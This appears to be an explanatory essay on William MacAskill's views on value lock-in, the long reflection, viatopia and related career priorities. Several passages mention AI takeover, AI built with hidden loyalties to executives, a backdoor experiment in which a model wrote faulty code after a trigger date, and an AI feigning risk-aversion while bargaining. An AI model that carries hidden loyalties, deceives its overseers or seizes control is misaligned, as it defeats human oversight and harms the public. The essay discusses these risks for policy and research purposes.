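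All these arguments assume that people can go on thinking and bargaining. MacAskill says his hopes for trade depend on a fairly liberal and equal world in which many people have substantial power. A dictator who locked in values early would prevent the agreement that optimists expect. So even people who believe in moral convergence have a reason to fear lock-in, and perhaps a stronger one than skeptics have, because they think an open future is more likely to go well.

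### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a near-best future as one with at least 90 percent of the value humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to an island. Whether the crew get there depends partly on the island's size, and they conclude that it is small.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost without restriction, war has ended and nature has recovered. This future could still fall far short of the best one possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that never left the solar system might achieve less than a billionth of what was possible. Its people might also own sentient AI systems, or misunderstand what makes a life go well.

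Small-looking errors could matter so much partly because the factors that make a future good may multiply together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society gets each of five factors 70 percent right. It has 70 percent of the possible value if their contributions add up, but only 17 percent if they multiply.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define such percentages using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 percent chance of the first and a 50 percent chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of the second. They admit that this makes their conclusion hard to accept, because it implies that we should hope for a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that even if we should hope for such a gamble, it doesn't follow that imposing it would be right.

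Someone who finds the gamble appalling may conclude that the wonderful future already has most of the value of the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that plausible moral views that are so easily satisfied are surprisingly difficult to construct, even among views that put an upper limit on how good a future can be. But the gamble is a good reason to suspect that the views they considered are missing something.

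If they are right, locking in today's values would probably be a serious mistake. But a society that keeps its options open could also miss a small target, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are unlikely to hit it by default. MacAskill's case therefore also depends on people using the time to work out what to aim for.

### Experiments, reflection and viatopia

MacAskill wants more political experiment and more cultural diversity. He suggests basing charter cities, which have their own laws, on almost any social theory, including Marxism and anarchism, to find out which produces the best society. *The Problem with Longtermism* (Quillette, 2022) objects to using cities full of real people as laboratories. The experiments also would not settle which society is best, since a Marxist and a conservative could agree on every fact about two cities and still disagree about which was better.

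MacAskill thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion, so he wants to protect free speech. His ideal is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good society would be. In the book he says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems or locking in values. He told 80,000 Hours that AI might speed up moral thinking as well as technology, so the process could take perhaps a decade.

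In *Better Futures*, MacAskill introduces the broader idea of viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have a very low risk of existential catastrophe, many flourishing moral outlooks, a wide range of possible futures still available, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. The long reflection is one form it might take.

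Viatopia has an advantage over traditional utopias because people with different ideals could all work towards it. But it is defined as a society able to guide itself to a very good future, which nobody disputes would be worth having. It remains to be shown that diversity and careful decision-making would produce such a society.

### The lock-in paradox

The long reflection would need protection from people who don't want to wait for it to finish. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas. He rejects leaving everything to competition, because the societies with the greatest military power could then suppress the rest, whatever their values were.

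The ideas MacAskill would protect are not neutral. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* equates his open society with the liberal one and credits moral progress to free speech, free markets and religious tolerance. Joshua Stein, in his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, notes that openness is a controversial value, though he thinks it is the prudent choice. MacAskill partly accepts this. He writes that if some lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should promote open-minded and exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better, partly because nobody would then have to race to lock in their values first.

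Openness differs from most values in that people in an open society can argue against it. They could even give it up, unless its defenders have locked it in by making that impossible. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, and these would ease the problem. A rule that lapses after 50 years binds nobody permanently, but people who dislike it can also wait for it to expire.

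In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser argues that promoting a plurality of values is different from accepting deep and lasting disagreement, which would mean tolerating closed-minded views as well. A believer who thinks God has already settled how people should live might see centuries of moral exploration as a disaster. Schliesser also says that MacAskill and his movement are acting as legislators for humanity without anyone's consent.

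MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that whether promoting values is hostile depends on the method. He contrasted dictators, who brainwash people, with the abolitionists, who wrote books, demonstrated and argued. This is a fair defence of persuasion, since nobody needs permission to make an argument, but it doesn't cover institutions that would prevent people from acting on their own values.

### Who would protect the reflection?

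In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that these institutions could cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. A power strong enough to limit competition between nations and protect centuries of reflection would also be strong enough to impose its own values. For example, MacAskill suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and somebody would have to enforce them against the world's largest countries. Hanson accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but he thinks central regulation would do it much faster. He says MacAskill doesn't consider this danger in the policies he favours.

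Schliesser notes that MacAskill recognises the general danger, since he criticises world government in the book because it might suppress valuable practices. But Schliesser also notes that MacAskill praises military rivalry in the same book for the technology it produces, two chapters after warning that a war between great powers could cause extinction. MacAskill wants enough rivalry to keep values diverse and enough control to keep everyone safe, and it is unclear which institutions could provide both. Schliesser thinks he neglects institutions generally. The Hundred Schools flourished during China's Warring States period, when no empire could impose a single view. Schliesser thinks anyone who values diversity should study what prevents empires, though he does not conclude that diversity requires war.

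Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, and so doubts that it will in future, though he says more of it probably wouldn't hurt. He welcomes MacAskill's call for experiments. The history of abolition gives Hanson's doubts some support. The Quakers argued about slavery in their meetings, but they were also trying to decide what made them Quakers, and they lived where giving up slaves cost comparatively little. If moral progress tends to come from unusual groups in unusual places, a calm global discussion might produce less of it than MacAskill hopes, and MacAskill's case for diversity is stronger than his case for the long reflection.

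Schliesser's other objection is that the case for permanent lock-in assumes something close to world peace. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and defend, and Schliesser thinks expecting such an agreement is utopian. MacAskill can reply that a single dominant country might achieve lock-in without one. But a long reflection that no country dominated would need a similar agreement, and great powers too hostile to sign one would not wait centuries for the philosophical work to be finished.

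## Whether this should be a career priority

Someone could accept everything MacAskill says about lock-in and still doubt that they should spend their career on it, because some other serious problems are much easier to make progress on.

### How strong the claim is

MacAskill calls the long-term future a key priority but not the only one, and his claim about careers applies only to the next few people who take up the work. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly and says it would have to give different advice if everyone followed its current advice.

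The claim also covers more work than it seems to, including AI alignment research. In 2022 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that an AI takeover would be pivotal because the future would then depend on what the AI systems cared about. On this view, alignment researchers are already working on the values that will guide civilisation. This makes his conclusion easier to accept, since many people who have never thought about lock-in want more alignment research. His more controversial claim is that some people should work on problems that would remain even if AI did exactly what its makers wanted.

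In the last chapter of What We Owe the Future, MacAskill gives cautious career advice, which is to do things that are fairly clearly good, keep options open and learn more. For someone starting out, this means trying several paths without committing much to any of them, and building skills that would be useful in more than one. The advice suits someone who has decades to act better than someone who expects AGI within five years, which MacAskill has since come to think is possible.

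### Where 80,000 Hours ranks it

On its main list of problems, 80,000 Hours ranks AI systems seizing power first, people using AI to seize or hold power second, and engineered pandemics third. Its career guide, *How to make a difference*, describes the three as nearly tied. Value lock-in is not listed separately, but 80,000 Hours gives it as a reason for the ranking, because events that fix power structures or values could affect every later generation. Digital minds and space governance are among its "emerging priorities", which are more speculative.

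80,000 Hours recently added concentrated power near the top of its problem list. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it announced a new article on AI-enabled power grabs, which replaced an older one on stable totalitarianism. It said this problem might deserve people's attention even more than AI takeover, partly because so few people work on it. It also said the problem might turn out to be less pressing, or might add little if people dealt with the others on the list.

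The career guide estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on concentrated power. Suppose the second figure is 50, and that each doubling of a field's workforce does the same amount of good. One more person would then achieve 20 times as much in the smaller field, if the two problems were equally important and equally easy to solve.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* rates the problem as one of the most pressing in the world, but says that too few people have tried anything for us to know what works. Because badly executed plans could backfire, it advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It tells only those well placed to help that working on the problem is probably their best option, which is much narrower advice than the rating suggests.

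These rankings are also weak evidence that MacAskill is right, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours and it says it relies on research from Forethought, among other groups. 80,000 Hours also says that a job that suits someone better could increase their impact a hundredfold, so a person may do more good working on a lower-ranked problem.

### The comparison with extinction

In his 2025 essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that human extinction might not be a permanent loss, because another civilisation could replace ours. Longtermists usually treat extinction as the clearest case of permanent loss. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

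If there were a 50 percent chance that a new civilisation would arise on Earth after human extinction, and a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle the region if none did, only a quarter of extinctions would leave the region empty. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth 75 percent less than if nothing would replace humanity. If they were half as good, it would be worth 37.5 percent less, and if they had no value, the possibility of replacement would make no difference.

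To judge how much preventing extinction matters, people therefore have to guess how good other civilisations would be, just as they do when judging how much preventing an AI takeover matters.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which would settle a great deal but leave much open. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each is equally likely. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer would put the chance of the good outcome at either 79 percent or 21 percent, depending on what had happened.

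If, as MacAskill thinks, most of the fall comes from events other than extinction or AI takeover, people who work only on those two risks are ignoring more than half of what this century will decide. But his figures are judgements. He offers the one-third estimate as his own view, and we have no other species' civilisation to compare with ours. The estimate also includes events that nobody can steer. For example, a war between two equally matched countries might settle much about the future, but leave no useful work for anyone to do beforehand.

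Another advantage of preventing extinction is that it would save people alive now. Cutting the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, according to the career guide, even without counting future generations. A dictatorship would also harm people alive today, but it is hard to say the same of a badly designed rule for allocating star systems.

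### Preventing seizures of power

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists the work he has in mind. He expects many of the ideas to prove misguided or even harmful, and says the most important next step is often more research.

He begins with autocracy. Coups have always needed the help of many people, and AI could do the work of most of them. A government might build military AI that obeys its leader instead of the law. A company might build AI that seems to serve its users but secretly advances the interests of a few executives. The career guide cites an experiment suggesting that this would be possible, in which researchers tampered with a model's training data so that it wrote secure code until a certain date and faulty code afterwards.

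An engineer could test AI systems for hidden loyalties, or design security that stops even senior executives from using the most powerful models without oversight. A lawyer or civil servant could draft rules that require AI to refuse to help with a coup, or arrange for an army to buy its AI from several suppliers. They would work for AI companies, governments and a handful of research groups. Inside a company or government, their work would be harder because powerful people can remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

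Some of MacAskill's other suggestions are riskier. He proposes speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't come to dominate, and admits that this could make an arms race worse.

### Shaping AI character

AI character means the dispositions, values and habits of advice that developers give an AI system. In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared choosing an AI's character to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the people who advise heads of state. He is most concerned about rare but very dangerous situations, such as someone asking an AI to help them seize power, and about situations that happen millions of times a day, whose effects add up.

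An AI asked for help with a moral dilemma could say that ethics is a matter of personal opinion, decline to advise, set out the main arguments, or help the person think them through. MacAskill believes customers would accept any of these, so companies have real freedom to choose. They may lose some of that freedom as people get used to one kind of behaviour and object to any other. He also accepts that commercial pressure and governments limit how much this work can achieve, especially in military AI.

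The job involves writing principles for an AI to follow, thinking of cases where they conflict, and checking how the AI behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI have teams that do this, and when MacAskill last heard, Google DeepMind did not. Even at the leading companies, only a few people make these decisions, which makes the jobs unusually influential but is also an example of the concentrated power MacAskill wants to prevent.

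Some AI safety researchers think an AI should have no vision of a good world and should only follow instructions. It would then have no goal that might lead it to seek power, and any sign that it had acquired one would be an obvious warning. MacAskill calls this "a great argument" but isn't sure it works. Models learn from text written by people who have goals, so an AI given none might pick up a bad one. An AI trained to obey every order might also come to behave like the sort of person who does that.

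As a compromise, he suggests that companies could use purely obedient AI internally, where they can record everything anyone does with it, and release AI with some broadly shared virtues to the public. This seems sensible if the records are good and someone independent reads them. Otherwise the people best placed to misuse AI would have the most obedient version of it.

### Space and digital minds

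MacAskill's worry about who claims space first also applies inside the solar system. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect it might outgrow all the others without fighting. In Forethought's list he suggests delaying decisions about claiming space, and in 2026 he proposed that nobody should settle other star systems before 2100.

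A space lawyer could try to add a clause to new laws or treaties requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks the clause might meet little opposition, because officials don't expect rapid expansion into space for decades. For the same reason, they may see no point in discussing it. The most likely employers are universities, space agencies and foreign ministries. The field is small, so one persuasive person could have a lot of influence, but only if governments still respected the clause once they could gain from breaking it.

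Work on digital minds concerns how we should treat AI systems that might be conscious or have interests. MacAskill says he doesn't know what a good society of humans and digital beings would look like. Owning such beings could amount to slavery, but if they could all vote, humans could soon be a tiny minority of voters.

Philosophers and scientists could study which AI systems might be conscious, and lawyers could work out whether any should own property or be paid. Anthropic has already hired for work on AI welfare, and MacAskill wants other companies to do the same. He thinks AI's economic and political rights should be discussed early too. Granting too many rights too soon could make it easier for AI to escape human control.

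MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people should also learn to make deals with AI systems. Suppose an AI with the wrong goals has a 50 percent chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will turn down anything less than 500 trillion. If each extra dollar matters less to it, as it does to most people, it might settle for far less. He therefore wants developers to train AI to be risk-averse in this sense, and suggests a foundation to honour promises made to AI. The plan would fail if an AI only pretended to be risk-averse, or if it didn't believe that anyone would pay.

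### Institutions for the intelligence explosion

Governments may have very little time to act once AI begins to improve itself quickly. MacAskill suggests that a panel of eminent scientists, including some sceptics, could declare that an intelligence explosion had begun, and that countries would then meet to decide what to do. Someone has to design the panel's test, recruit its members and persuade governments to take part.

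MacAskill takes Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, as one model. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. People who want to do this work could join a government department, an international organisation or a policy research group. Others could build AI tools for forecasting and negotiation, or help civil servants learn to use them.

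If governments build superintelligence themselves, MacAskill would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States acting alone. If each of five democracies had a 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, and those risks were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03 percent. The same technology would affect all five, so the actual chance would be higher, but the coalition would still be safer than any single member. MacAskill is less sure whether a coalition would be better than leaving development to private companies.

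### Would anyone know if it worked?

Someone who spends 30 years on the law of outer space may never learn whether they did any good, while a malaria charity can find out whether fewer children are dying. The 80,000 Hours career guide acknowledges that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health, pandemics or factory farming, and that experts disagree radically about what needs doing.

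Some of the work allows useful tests. One team can hide a loyalty in an AI system and see whether another team finds it, and a campaigner can see whether a law passes. These tests show whether people are good at their jobs, but even a well-drafted law could make the long-term future worse. 80,000 Hours replies that it goes by expected value and so accepts a lot of uncertainty, including about whether work on a problem has much effect.

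This reply requires some reason to think that the work is more likely to help than to harm. Dictatorships have such a bad record that we have good reason to think this about preventing coups. We have much less reason to be confident about how to divide up the galaxy, so people who need to see results have good reason to choose something else.

### Whose values?

MacAskill has already distinguished persuading people from forcing them. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he adds that this work should mostly make the future better by the lights of many different values, rather than give one set of values more influence. Other people are more likely to help with such work than to resist it, and anyone would choose it if they didn't know which values they would hold. People who seek power for good reasons should also doubt that they will use it well.

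MacAskill also gives a counterargument that favors concentrated power. Suppose the future will be good only if society gets five separate questions right, and it has an even chance on each. If different people decide each question independently, the chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If one person decides everything, and is equally likely to be right about all five or wrong about all five, the chance is 50 percent. MacAskill doesn't conclude that one person should be in charge. But his view that the best futures are a small target gives people a reason to look for the right ruler, which is dangerous if they think they have found one.

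The hostility objection is weakest against work that stops anyone from taking over, because people who disagree about almost everything can agree that no one should be able to stage a coup with a robot army. It is stronger against work on AI character, because somebody has to decide which virtues are uncontroversial.

### Does AI takeover come first?

If AI systems seize control, human constitutions and space treaties may become irrelevant. One could conclude that everyone should work on preventing a takeover first.

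The risk of an AI takeover isn't enough reason to postpone this work. Even if a takeover had a 50 percent chance of happening, work that mattered only if humans stayed in control would keep half its expected value. The main problem with postponing it is that there may not be time later, since MacAskill expects many of the decisions to come in quick succession. Some work also helps with both problems. For example, a test that finds a loyalty an executive planted in an AI might also find a goal the AI acquired by accident.

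MacAskill adds that AI character could matter even if AI took over. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth while it used the resources of other star systems. But he thinks most of the benefit would come if alignment succeeds, and he accepts that giving AI good values can conflict with letting people correct it. For someone equally suited to either job, the case for choosing his broader programme over alignment research depends mainly on how few people work on that programme.

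### Why not pause AI now?

When 80,000 Hours asked its audience for questions to put to MacAskill in 2026, the most popular was why he doesn't campaign for a pause, which would seem to be the simplest way to keep options open. He would like one later, when AI has reached roughly human level and can do AI research itself, because that is when progress could be fastest and most dangerous. By then AI could also help with safety research, more governments would understand what was happening, and researchers could study systems only slightly weaker than the most dangerous ones.

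MacAskill thinks a ban on new training runs today would do harm. He considers the leading companies "surprisingly sensible" and thinks a pause would let less scrupulous ones catch up. Companies could also keep buying chips during the pause, so when it ended or someone broke it, they would have far more computing power and the intelligence explosion would be faster. Limiting the supply of chips seems more promising to him, although rivals could still catch up and factories could stand ready to start production. He would rather campaign for less burdensome measures that governments are more likely to adopt, such as making companies publish how their AI should behave and prove that it behaves that way.

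This argument relies heavily on the good sense of today's leading companies, which could change with their managers or their finances. It also relies on being able to slow AI development later. MacAskill writes in *How to Make the Future Better* that laws to slow improvements in AI software would be hard to enforce, and that each country would be tempted to race ahead in secret. He hopes that leaders will agree to slow down because they have the most to lose from upheaval, and that spying will make cheating hard to hide.

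Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thinks some people should start preparing now for a pause in AI development that might be needed later, and MacAskill agrees. They could work out how to track the world's AI chips, or how the United States and China could check that neither was training a dangerous model. MacAskill suggests a plan for both countries to bring chips to Switzerland and destroy them together. People could do this work whether they want a pause now or later.
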